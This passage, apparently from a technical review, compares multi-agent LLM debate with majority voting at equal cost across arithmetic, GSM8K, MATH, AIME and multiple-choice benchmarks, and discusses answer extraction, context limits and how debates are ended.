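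A word problem about a download is a clearer example of two partial solutions combining into a correct one. Carla is downloading a 200-gigabyte file at two gigabytes a minute. After 40% of it, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. The answer is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. ChatGPT allowed only 60 minutes for the second download and answered 120. Google's Bard answered 100, but its solution correctly included 100 minutes for a full download. ChatGPT then revised its answer to 160, which a vote between the two first answers could not have produced.

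Debate can also lead agents to a correct answer that only a minority of them gave at first. On an MMLU question about the numbers on the faces of a cube, three agents chose three different options, which would have tied a vote, and then all settled on the correct one.

Du and colleagues also publish debates that ended in wrong answers. In one problem, a concertgoer reports an audience of 48, which overstates the true number by 20%. One agent correctly answered 40, and the other took 20% off 48 to get 38. After debating, both answered 38. Another problem asks how many toys a fifth worker makes per hour, and the answer is 18. The agents began with 22 and 2, both wrong. One of them reached the correct answer on its second attempt, but on the third both answered 3.6.

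These cases show that debate can reach a correct answer that no agent gave at first, but not how often it does. Du and colleagues report finding "many" such cases without counting them. To calculate a rate, one would need to know how many questions had only wrong first answers and how many of those the debate corrected. To judge the net effect, one would also need to know how many right answers the agents gave up.

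A vote can also reach an answer that is missing from the first attempts, because a fresh sample may find it. When three agents each revise once, three of their six generations are revisions, while a vote uses all six on independent attempts. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each independent attempt is right 60% of the time. A vote over six attempts, with ties broken at random, is right 68.3% of the time. Agents in Du and colleagues' debates agreed at the end on about 89% of arithmetic and GSM8K questions, so a final vote among them adds little. For debate to break even, a revised answer would therefore have to be right nearly 68% of the time by itself, which means that reading other solutions would have to raise an agent's accuracy by about eight points.

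### Opposed debaters and a judge

Du and colleagues give all their agents the same task and don't require them to disagree. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) instead assign the agents opposite sides. They do this to counter what they call degeneration of thought, in which a model that has settled on an answer rarely comes up with a new idea when asked to reflect.

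An affirmative debater answers first. A negative debater, prompted to disagree, then gives its reasons and its own answer. The debaters take turns, and each sees the whole debate so far. After each exchange, a third model acting as judge decides whether the debate has produced a solution. If there is still no solution after three exchanges, the judge must pick an answer from the transcript.

In one test question, the model must work out how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. Dividing the circumferences gives three, and both a single chain of thought and reflection produced that answer. The negative debater pointed out that the trip around the large circle adds a turn, for a total of four.

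Liang and colleagues collected 200 questions of this type, each with a tempting wrong answer. GPT-3.5 solved 28.0% with a single chain of thought, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate, which generated about two and a half times as much text as a single attempt. The comparison may be unfair to self-consistency, because the experiments used a temperature of 0. If that setting also applied to self-consistency, its samples would have been nearly identical.

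Other groups have had worse results with the design on ordinary questions. When Du and colleagues tried it, it scored 51.5% on arithmetic, 61.0% on GSM8K and 46.0% on MMLU, well below a single agent on all three. Smit and colleagues also found that it lowered accuracy relative to the first debater's opening answer, which they attributed to the second debater having to contradict even correct answers. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports a similar contrast on newer models. Debate in the style of Du and colleagues beat a single agent on most datasets, while opposed debate often did poorly and sometimes scored below a single agent.

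The difference probably depends on how often the opening answer is right. An opponent who must disagree is usually right to do so on trick questions that the model gets wrong 72% of the time, but not on word problems that it gets right 77% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, since Liang and colleagues measured a small gain on GSM8K, from 70.2% to 73.8%.

How much the agents disagree also matters. Liang and colleagues varied the instructions from agreeing on every point to disagreeing on every point, and measured the quality of translations from Chinese. Some disagreement helped, but requiring it on every point was not the best setting. Smit and colleagues likewise found that adjusting how much the agents agree could improve debate considerably, in some cases enough to outperform every non-debate method they tested.

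### Fewer readers, or one summary

In the basic protocol every agent reads every other, which becomes expensive as the group grows. One remedy is to let each agent read only some of the others. Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, treat the agents as points in a network, with a line between any two that read each other. For $n$ agents and $e$ lines, the density of the network is

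$$D = \frac{2e}{n(n-1)},$$

which is 1 when everyone reads everyone. With six agents in a ring, each reads two neighbors, there are six lines and the density is 2/5. An idea then needs three rounds of revision to reach the agent on the opposite side.

The experiment tested four densities with GPT-3.5 on 100 questions from each benchmark. The MATH questions were all algebra problems. Every network started from the same first answers, so differences between the rows come from the later exchange.

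| Others that each agent reads | MATH algebra (%) | GSM8K (%) | Input tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.0 ± 1.4 | 84.5 ± 1.5 | – |
| 4 | 67.5 ± 2.0 | 83.5 ± 0.5 | 13–15% |
| 3 | 63.0 ± 1.8 | 86.5 ± 1.5 | 29% |
| 2 | 66.0 ± 2.3 | 84.5 ± 0.8 | 42–44% |

Accuracy does not rise or fall steadily with density, so the safest conclusion is that agents can read far less without losing accuracy. Self-consistency scored 60% and 80% on the same tasks. However, these experiments used a temperature of only 0.25, which limits the variety among the answers being voted on.

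Agents lose nothing by seeing fewer of each other's solutions, which seems odd if the point of debate is to consider other views. To look for an explanation, Li, Du and colleagues gave an agent between two and five solutions and varied how many were right. More solutions helped when most were right, but misled the agent more often when most were wrong. This test covered only three questions, with 100 runs for each setting. They also noticed that agents almost never changed their minds once they all agreed, and that sparse networks took longer to agree, which left more rounds for correcting mistakes.

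Some later systems choose the readers by estimating which peers will be useful. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) argues for a much simpler rule that assigns each agent different peers at random.

A central summarizer, which Du and colleagues used for large groups, also reduces how much the agents must read. If one summary serves the whole group, total reading grows in proportion to the number of agents, not to its square. Summaries also raised accuracy slightly, from 85.0% to 87.0% on GSM8K and from 71.1% to 73.0% on MMLU with three agents. In one mode of ChatEval, a debate system in Smit and colleagues' comparison, the summary replaces the whole earlier discussion. However, a summary may leave out a step that another agent needs.

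### Ways to end a debate

A debate needs a rule for turning the agents' last messages into one answer. The agents can vote or continue until enough of them agree, or a judge can decide. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven rules while keeping the rest of the debate the same. Three required agreement from more than half of the agents, more than two-thirds, or all of them. In the other four, the agents voted by choosing one answer, ranking the answers, approving any number of them, or dividing 25 points among them.

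With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, consensus did somewhat better on knowledge questions, averaging 54.0% on MMLU against 51.7% for voting. Voting did better on reasoning tasks, but by very different margins. It scored 54.8% against 28.4% on long murder mysteries, while the two were almost level on StrategyQA, at 58.6% and 58.4%. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agents tended to approve every answer. The better rule may also depend on the model. In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that consensus generally worked better for models with 30 billion parameters or more, and voting for models with about eight billion.

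Debates decided by consensus ended after 1.4 rounds on average, and those decided by voting ended after 3.4. Most of that gap comes from the design, since Kaesberg and colleagues allowed no vote until the third round was over. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell slightly as they added rounds before the vote. Du and colleagues had seen arithmetic scores rise over four rounds, so the best length seems to depend on the task. Kaesberg and colleagues improved results by having every agent draft an answer before any discussion, as agents already do in Du and colleagues' protocol.

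Early agreement is a fairly good sign that the answer is correct. In the debates analyzed in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), those that ended after one round reached the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer ones. The longer debates presumably included the harder questions, so the figures don't show that extra rounds cause errors. But *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that debate consistently increased the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer.

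A judge can stop a debate as soon as it accepts an answer. Liang and colleagues found that this produced better translations than running every debate to a fixed length. The debaters' quality mattered more than the judge's. On a five-point scale, human raters gave 3.47 to translations from GPT-3.5 debaters with a weaker model as judge, and 3.25 when the models swapped roles.

A judge may also favor one side for the wrong reasons. GPT-4 judged two sets of 200 debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. It chose GPT-4's answer 136 times when GPT-4 was on the negative side and 120 times when GPT-4 was on the affirmative side. Liang and colleagues read this as a preference for the judge's own model. But GPT-4 was also the stronger debater, so some of those verdicts may have been correct.

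## Arithmetic and word problems at equal cost

The evidence for debate on word problems comes from small tests. Over three sets of 100 GSM8K problems, Du and colleagues measured about 83% accuracy for debate and 78% for a vote. Other groups have since tested more problems, newer models and other designs of debate, and the vote has usually matched or beaten debate on school word problems. Debate does relatively better on harder problems, but by small margins. Some results on both sides also seem to reflect how a program collected the answers rather than how well the models reasoned.

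### A rerun on all of GSM8K

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the original experiment with the same prompts and three agents. They used a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and ran all 1,319 test problems instead of 100.

| Answers generated | Vote (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 (one round of revision) |
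| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 (two rounds of revision) |

A single answer scored 76.7%, and a vote over three scored 82.5%. When three agents each revised their answer once, the score rose to 83.2%, about nine more problems than the three-answer vote. Replacing the three revisions with fresh attempts, for a vote over six answers, gained about 37 problems. A second round of revision added nothing, while voting kept improving with more answers. With nine answers, voting closed 49% of the gap between a single answer's score and a perfect score, and debate closed 27%.

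With this many problems, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the 5.2-point gap at nine answers is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 2.1-point gap at six answers is less certain on its own.

Huang and colleagues concluded that debate is a kind of self-consistency. Both methods reduce several attempts to one answer, but debate uses a model to choose it, while self-consistency selects the most common answer.

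The scores of Du and colleagues for a single agent and for debate are both within half a point of the rerun's. Their votes, however, did far worse than the 85.3% that Huang and colleagues got from six answers, a difference of nearly three standard errors if the three sets of problems don't overlap. Debate did about equally well in both experiments, so the poor voting result in the original is what needs explaining.

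### Five designs on four models

Huang and colleagues tested one model and one way of debating. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared five designs on nine benchmarks with four models. Two of the designs were Du and colleagues' procedure and Liang and colleagues' judged debate between opposing agents. The other three were Exchange-of-Thought, ChatEval and AgentVerse. In Exchange-of-Thought, three agents with different personalities also see how consistently each of the others has stuck to its answer. In ChatEval, agents playing a member of the public, a critic and a scientist speak in turn. In AgentVerse, one agent recruits experts for the question, a solver and several critics work on it, and an evaluator decides whether they need another round.

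Each method got about six model calls per question, and Zhang and colleagues ran everything three times. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The last column shows the best result from the four other designs in each row, which favors debate in the comparison.

| Model | Task | One reasoning path | Vote | Debate as in Du and colleagues | Best other debate |
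|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 93.6 | 95.7 | 94.9 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MATH | 72.9 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 75.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | GSM8K | 85.8 | 90.3 | 86.9 | 87.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | MATH | 30.6 | 35.1 | 34.3 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 80.1 | 79.5 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 40.1 | 42.3 | 40.2 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GSM8K | 92.1 | 83.2 | 88.3 | 92.5 |
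| Llama 3.1 70B | MATH | 37.1 | 49.7 | 48.6 | 58.7 |

Voting scored higher than debate in 33 of 40 comparisons on mathematics, counting each debate design separately. The most credible exceptions are on MATH with GPT-4o-mini, where the original debate design beat voting by 1.4 points and Exchange-of-Thought beat it by 2.0. These leads are small but probably not just sampling noise, since the standard deviations over the three runs were between 0.5 and 1.2 points.

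Four of debate's seven wins come from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and that model's scores are hard to trust. Its vote on GSM8K scored nine points below a single reasoning path. That could happen if the model's most common answer were often wrong even though it still reached the right one fairly frequently, but this is unlikely on problems it solves 92% of the time. More probably, the count missed some correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also give two scores for the same debate with this model on MATH, 48.6% in one table and 57.3% in another, and the higher one would beat the vote.

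The comparison may also have put some of the debates at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning in the vote, but not in ChatEval or in the debate modeled on Du and colleagues. When they added the request to the latter debate with GPT-4o-mini, its score stayed at 75.4% on MATH and went from 94.9% to 94.7% on GSM8K. They did not run this check on the small Llama, whose debates did worst. Its AgentVerse runs scored only 5.5% on GSM8K, although the model solves 80% of the problems alone, which suggests that it couldn't follow the protocol's many roles and required formats.

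Larger debates did not change the overall result much. Zhang and colleagues raised the number of agents from three to nine and the number of rounds from two to four, counting the first answers as a round. On GSM8K, Exchange-of-Thought kept improving as agents were added and eventually passed a single reasoning path, but it still did clearly worse than a vote that used a similar number of tokens.

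### Longer debates against five answers

*Debate or Vote* gives debate a larger budget than the vote. The vote counts five agents' first answers. Each debate also starts with five agents, then adds two, three or five rounds of revision, for a total of 15 to 30 answers when every agent reads all the others. In a sparse version, each agent reads only some of the others, and in a centralized version, one agent combines the group's answers in each round. The tests used 300 GSM8K problems and 100 arithmetic expressions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

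| Model | Task | One agent | Vote, 5 answers | Full debate, 2 rounds | Full debate, 5 rounds | Sparse debate, 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 73.9 | 87.3 | 79.3 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic | 73.2 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

The vote scored highest in every comparison in the table, using a sixth to a third as many answers as a full debate generates. More rounds of debate mostly lowered accuracy. Between the second and fifth rounds, the Qwen model lost five points on GSM8K and nine on arithmetic, and only Llama's arithmetic improved. Centralized debates did worst, with Qwen scoring 43% on arithmetic after two rounds.

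With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the methods were almost level on GSM8K. The vote scored 94.3% and the full debate 94.0%, a difference of one problem in 300. A single agent, however, had an oddly low score of 75.7%, more than 11 points below the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Chance can't explain this, because the figure averages five runs that differed by only about a point. The sparse debate with the larger model also jumped from 84.3% after two rounds to 93.7% after three.

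Both odd results could come from answers that were cut off or misformatted. The experiments capped every response at 512 tokens, and a solution that ran past the cap or left out the required final line was marked wrong even if its reasoning was sound. A vote can still reach the right number when a few samples are lost this way, but a single agent has no other samples to fall back on. If this happened, the gap between the single agent and the vote overstates how much voting improved the model's reasoning. The near tie between vote and debate is less affected, because the debate also ends in a vote.

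### Opposite results on arithmetic

On arithmetic, the two sets of experiments gave opposite results. Du and colleagues measured 81.8% accuracy for debate and 75.0% for a vote over the same number of answers. In *Debate or Vote*, the vote beat the full debate by 23 points with Qwen and by seven with Llama after two rounds. The tasks look nearly identical, since both use random expressions with six numbers, but the set-ups differ in several ways.

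Du and colleagues ran shorter debates, in which three agents revised once, while the later experiments had five agents revise at least twice. But in a *Debate or Vote* test with three GPT-4 agents, voting still scored higher than a debate with a single revision, 99.7% to 98.7%. Du and colleagues also saw arithmetic scores rise with more rounds. Extra rounds therefore don't seem to explain the reversal.

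The strength of the models doesn't explain the opposite outcomes any better. Their starting points were similar: alone, GPT-3.5 solved 67.0% of the expressions in the original test, and Llama solved 73.2% in the later one. The difference in expressions may matter a little. Du and colleagues used only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so every answer was a whole number. The later set includes a division, so many answers are decimals, and agents can round the same correct result differently.

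Du and colleagues used fixed rules to search for each agent's answer in its free text. In *Debate or Vote*, the prompt tells each agent to finish with its answer in curly brackets, which a program can locate more reliably. The paper compares the two approaches on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B and finds that changing only how the program reads and collects the answers reverses whether the vote or the debate scores higher. With the bracketed answers, the vote scored 94.0% and the debate 88.7%. With the older rules, the vote scored 67.0% and the debate 75.3%.

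Fixed rules probably do less harm to debated answers because revised solutions are often short. In the treasure-chest example from Du and colleagues, the final messages only agree with a peer and restate the total, so they contain few other numbers for the program to pick up by mistake, while a long first solution contains many. The program must also have misread the same questions repeatedly. Voting would have repaired most random losses, but with the older rules it added less than one point to a single agent's 66.2%.

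This makes answer extraction the best candidate explanation for the conflicting results, but nobody ran the same test on the arithmetic expressions. It also doesn't easily explain the low majority-vote scores on GSM8K in the original experiment. Misread answers should have lowered the single agent's score too, yet that score matched the rerun by Huang and colleagues. With only 100 problems, the match could be luck. Samples that were too similar to one another would also produce low majority-vote scores, without affecting single attempts.

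### Twenty-three small models

The broadest and most recent comparison at equal numbers of answers is *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), which tested 23 open models from 11 families of developers, ranging from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. The paper used small models because stronger ones leave too few errors for any method to correct. Three agents answered and then revised twice (three rounds in the paper's terms), using the prompts of Du and colleagues, for nine answers in total. The vote counted nine independent answers from the same model, drawn with the same spread of temperatures. Every method answered the same 100 questions per task.

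On GSM8K, a single agent averaged 87.9%, debate 91.2% and the vote 91.0%. Debate and voting each closed about a quarter of the single agent's gap to a perfect score. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the surface details of GSM8K problems, debate scored 91.5% and the vote 91.1%, so memorization of the original problems is unlikely to explain the tie.

The vote scored higher for 14 of the 23 models, debate for five, and four were level. The averages are close mainly because of one older model, Mistral 7B, which scored 55% in debate and 40% in the vote. Without it, the vote would lead by about half a point on average.

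Three of debate's other wins came from models in the Qwen3.5 family, with leads of four to seven points. Each time, the vote scored two or three points below a single agent, much as it did for the large Llama in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Voting may have hurt performance, but with 100 problems the drops could also be due to noise or lost answers.

The methods now perform about equally well on arithmetic. Single agents averaged 91.2%, debates 91.5% and votes 90.6%, and 20 of the 23 models solved at least 96% of the expressions alone. Debate's slight lead over voting depends on one model, Phi-4-mini, which scored 96% alone and in debate but 67% in a vote. Of the other three models, two did better in a vote and one in a debate. The disagreement over arithmetic now matters mostly for what it shows about measurement, since even a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 97%.

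### Measured costs

Ferreira and colleagues also measured how much more computation a debate takes than a vote over the same number of answers. They timed jobs of 100 problems on a workstation with two consumer graphics cards and counted the tokens in every stored conversation.

| | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Average over five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for one agent | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Minutes for a vote over nine answers | 8 | 18 | 12 |
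| Minutes for a debate with nine answers | 11 | 23 | 20 |
| Time, debate relative to vote | 1.3× | 1.3× | 1.6× |
| Tokens written, debate relative to vote | 1.2× | 0.8× | 1.1× |
| All tokens, debate relative to vote | 2.3× | 3.4× | 3.4× |

On GSM8K, debating agents generated fewer tokens than voting agents, perhaps because agents shorten their solutions once they can refer to those of others. But debate still used more tokens in total because its agents read far more. Averaged over the tasks, debating agents read about ten times as many tokens as voting agents. A debate on GSM8K used enough tokens for a vote to sample about 30 answers instead of nine.

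Those extra answers would have raised accuracy little for most of these models, since Li and colleagues found that a model already strong on GSM8K gains little beyond ten samples. Counting tokens instead of answers favors voting, but here it mostly affects the comparison of how many tokens each method needs to reach a given accuracy, not which method is more accurate.

Debate took about a third longer on the mathematical tasks. This difference is smaller than three consecutive steps would lead one to expect, because Ferreira and colleagues processed all the problems together in each round, which kept the hardware busy. The often-quoted factor of 1.6 is an average that also includes multiple-choice questions and biographies, where the difference was larger.

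### Transcripts that outgrow the context window

Debate can also fail because an agent runs out of context, which can look like bad reasoning. In the set-up used by Ferreira and colleagues, the text an agent has to read grows with every round. Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens in one turn, so the text can fill the context window before the last round. The agent then has no room to write and returns an empty answer, which the scoring program marks as wrong.

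To avoid this, the window needs room for roughly

$$\text{agents} \times \text{rounds} \times \text{tokens per turn},$$

with the first answers counted as a round. If three agents each write 5,000 tokens in three rounds, that is 45,000 tokens, too many for a window of 32,000. A vote over the same nine answers never needs more than the question and one solution at a time.

Ferreira and colleagues found the problem in five models first run with windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. In the worst cases, which included GSM8K with seven Qwen3.5-27B agents, 93% to 100% of the final answers were empty. Across 276 combinations of model, task and team size, including multiple-choice tasks, debate at first trailed voting by 1.84 points. The gap fell to 0.30 points when they left out the affected runs, and to 0.06 when they repeated those runs with a window of about 131,000 tokens. The GSM8K scores of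 91.2% and 91.0% come from the corrected runs.

A larger context window only postpones the problem. When three agents could each think for about 41,000 tokens, the text they had to read before their last answer reached 100,000 to 112,000 tokens. The program had to shorten that answer to fit the largest window available.

Token limits can also put the vote at a disadvantage. On a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off some models mid-reasoning. The limit affected debating agents less, because they could adopt a peer's answer and finish early. Debate led by 3.2 points under this limit, but the vote led by 0.6 points after Ferreira and colleagues raised it. Comparisons that use reasoning models therefore need to report how many answers were empty or cut off.

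### Harder problems and weaker models

GSM8K is a poor test of debate if debate has an advantage only on difficult problems. Yang and colleagues varied the difficulty, comparing votes over 16 answers with debates that could generate up to 16. In the debates, two agents answered eight times each, four answered four times each, or eight answered twice each. The problem sets included MATH500, which has 500 competition problems, and the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. Scores for the open Qwen models are averages of three runs, and scores for the two GPT models come from a single run.

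| Model | MATH500, vote (%) | MATH500, 2 agents (%) | MATH500, 4 agents (%) | MATH500, 8 agents (%) | AIME, vote (%) | AIME, best debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 51.5 | 52.9 | 59.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1 | 69.2 | 71.3 | 72.0 | 8.9 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 76.0 | 78.1 | 80.2 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 20.6 | 20.0 |
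| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 77.2 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 16.7 | 13.3 |

On MATH500, the vote beat every form of debate except the one with eight GPT-4o-mini agents, which led by 0.4 points, or two problems in a single run. Zhang and colleagues had also found debate slightly ahead with this model on competition problems, so the two methods are probably close in that setting. Both leads are much smaller than the 11 points that Du and colleagues reported for GPT-4 on MATH.

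For every model in the table, debates among eight agents with one revision did better on MATH500 than debates among four agents with three revisions, and debates between two agents with seven revisions did worst of the three. With the total number of answers fixed, debates did better when more of those answers were independent first answers, which are also what a vote uses. A single agent revising its own answer did worse still. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 46.4% after 16 rounds of this.

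On AIME, by contrast, the three smallest models did better in their best debate than in a vote, while the three stronger ones did better in the vote. Yang and colleagues think that voting works poorly when a weak model faces a very hard problem, because its answers vary widely and the right one may turn up only once. Counting doesn't distinguish that answer from wrong ones that are just as rare. In a debate, agents that read the solution may recognize that it works and adopt it.

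The explanation is plausible, but these differences amount to very few problems. Yang and colleagues write that debate doubles the AIME score of the 3-billion-parameter model, but their table shows that score rising from 8.9% to 11.1%. The score that doubled was the 1.5-billion model's, which rose from 2.2% to 4.4%, or from an average of 1.3 problems solved out of 60 to 2.7. Comparing the best of three debate arrangements with a single vote also favors debate. With eight agents, the 7-billion model solved an average of ten problems by debate and just over nine by voting.

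In this comparison, debates could stop early and often needed fewer than 16 answers, while the vote always drew 16. A vote that stops early would also save answers on easy problems, but Yang and colleagues did not include one.

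## Commonsense and knowledge questions at equal cost

The studies that compared voting and debate on word problems also tested both methods on multiple-choice questions about everyday life, science and professional subjects. Agents can check a peer's subtraction by redoing it, but they have no such check for a CommonsenseQA question about whether having fun feels more like "pleasure" or "laughter". Voting does slightly better on average on the everyday questions, and the two methods perform about equally on most exam questions. Results vary a lot between models, and one of the widest gaps comes largely from a missing instruction in a prompt.

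### CommonsenseQA

The table gives accuracy in percent. All the debates follow Du and colleagues' design.

| Study | Model | One agent | Vote | Debate | Vote minus debate | Larger than the noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 83.8 | 80.7 | +3.1 | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.7 | 81.3 | 79.4 | +1.9 | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1 | 74.4 | 70.9 | +3.5 | Yes |
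| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 82.4 | 81.2 | 81.9 | −0.8 | Doubtful |
| *Debate or Vote* | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | −2.7 | No |
| *Debate or Vote* | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 | +5.3 | Doubtful |
| *Debate or Vote* | GPT-4 | – | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 | No |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Average of 23 | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | +2.3 | Yes |

Both methods used about six answers in the first four rows and nine in the last. In *Debate or Vote*, the debates generated three times as many answers as the vote counted.

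Three of Zhang and colleagues' four gaps are much larger than the variation between runs. The Qwen and Llama results in *Debate or Vote* rest on 300 questions, so debate leads the vote by eight questions with Qwen and trails it by 16 with Llama. If the two scores in each row came from separate samples, the standard errors of these gaps would be about 3.0 and 3.5 points. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because both methods answered the same questions. All nine of the paper's debate settings beat the vote with Qwen and lost to it with Llama. That looks like a real difference between the models, although the nine settings are far from independent tests because they share the same questions.

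The average from Ferreira and colleagues is the best evidence for the vote (p = 0.011). The vote scored higher for 16 models, debate scored higher for three, and the two methods tied for four. But the median lead was only one point, and more than half of the total advantage came from three of the four smallest models, where the vote led by nine or ten points.

Neither method helped the strongest models much. The eight of the 23 models that scored at least 85% alone averaged 87.0% alone, 87.1% with debate and 87.5% with voting. Selecting models by their solo scores slightly inflates the solo average, which makes the gains look smaller. There may also be little room to improve, since people scored 88.9% on this dataset.

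Long debates seem to hurt here. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, Ferreira and colleagues measured 79.2% for a vote over the first answers, 81.0% after one revision and 78.6% after four. Qwen's score in *Debate or Vote* also fell, from 85.7% after two rounds to 84.3% after five, even though the average agent's accuracy rose from 82.8% to 83.4%. The final vote added 2.9 points to the average agent's score after two rounds but only 0.9 after five, presumably because the agents had grown more alike, leaving fewer errors that a vote could correct.

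### Debaters that answered with a letter

Zhang and colleagues ended their prompt for multiple-choice questions with the words "The answer is". As on the mathematical tasks, they asked for step-by-step reasoning in the vote but not in these debates. Some debaters therefore opened with only an option letter, with no reasoning for their peers to read.

In Zhang and colleagues' transcript of the question about having fun, two agents first chose pleasure and one chose laughter, all without giving a reason. After reading one another's answers, the two switched to laughter and the third switched to pleasure, so the majority flipped. All three cited their peers' answers in explaining the change, and the two that moved to laughter also argued that it is a more direct expression of fun. The researchers conclude that agents react to whether their answers differ, but they present this as a case study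 and did not measure how often it happens.

They then repeated the GPT-4o-mini debates with a request for step-by-step reasoning.

| Benchmark | Debate without the request (%) | Debate with the request (%) | Vote with the request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.7 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.8 | 93.7 | 93.9 |
| MMLU | 74.7 | 84.1 | 82.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.8 | 65.3 | 66.3 |

Most of the vote's lead on the first two benchmarks disappears. On MMLU, debate goes from 7.4 points behind to 2.0 points ahead, a larger lead than variation between runs would explain. This is one of the clearest wins for debate among copies of a single model when both methods use the same number of answers. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the test with the other three models, so the vote's leads for Claude and the small Llama in the first table may be inflated too.

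Much of this improvement comes from the request rather than the debate. The same request raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with a single answer from 65.3% to 80.7% on MMLU and from 79.5% to 82.9% on CommonsenseQA.

### Exam questions and two-way choices

On MMLU, Ferreira and colleagues report averages of 76.8% for the vote and 76.5% for debate. Debate scored higher for 12 models and the vote for seven, so the tie does not come from averaging lopsided results. On MMLU-Pro the vote led by 62.8% to 60.8%, but scores for individual models swung by up to 20 points in both directions. Qwen3.5-27B scored 78% alone and 53% in debate, which looks more like lost answers than bad reasoning. I would not read much into a two-point gap between averages of such scores, so the safer comparison is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

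 On those questions a single agent scored 49.1%, debate 54.3% and the vote 54.9%, so harder questions did not favor debate either.

The smaller tests in *Debate or Vote* give little further evidence that either method is better. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a described scene, the vote and the debate tied at 80.3% with Qwen2.5-7B, and the vote led by less than two points with Llama and less than one with GPT-4. On the 126 formal logic questions from MMLU, debate led by two questions with Qwen and by one with Llama. On professional medicine, which method did better again depended on the model. Debate led by 1.1 points with Qwen, and the vote led by 3.3 with Llama.

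Evidence on two-way choices is limited, since none of these three studies used StrategyQA. The closest substitute is a task in *Debate or Vote* where models choose the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot responses. Qwen and Llama scored between 48% and 53% with either method, close to chance.

### Why these questions may differ from arithmetic

When a question has few answer options, wrong answers are more likely to match, which should weaken a vote. The averages from Ferreira and colleagues show no clear sign of this. Voting closed 29% of the gap between the single agent's score and a perfect score on CommonsenseQA, 23% on MMLU and 26% on GSM8K. However, some of those gains probably came from recovering from unusable answers, since one model alone scored 17% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would give a model the same questions with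 and without the options.

A model that has learned a wrong fact may also tend to repeat it across samples, and its copies in a debate will have learned it too, whereas a multiplication slip can disappear in the next sample. The Qwen results in *Debate or Vote* fit this explanation, since voting closed 53% of the gap on GSM8K but only 8% on CommonsenseQA. An experiment that used the answer key to freeze each agent's answer once it was right also fits. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 89.3% after two, three and five rounds, so discussion beyond the second round brought no further questions to a correct majority. Disputed official answers would produce the same pattern, so these results don't establish which is the cause.

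Some wrong options are also very close to the right one. Zhang and colleagues quote a question about what an imaginative child could do with a story, whose options include both "picture it" and "visualize". An agent can easily justify switching between options this similar. This may be why Liang and colleagues' opposed debate scored only 68.1% here with GPT-4o-mini, against 82.9% for one reasoned answer. None of these studies tested this explanation by replacing the tempting options with irrelevant ones.

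Du and colleagues found that hiding agents' reasoning lowered debate's MMLU score by eight points, more than on arithmetic or word problems. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether reasoning is of little use to agents when there is no calculation to check, and the result counts against that idea. But MMLU includes mathematics and logic, so the result may not apply to everyday questions, where no one ran the same comparison.

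### When a model reviews its own answer

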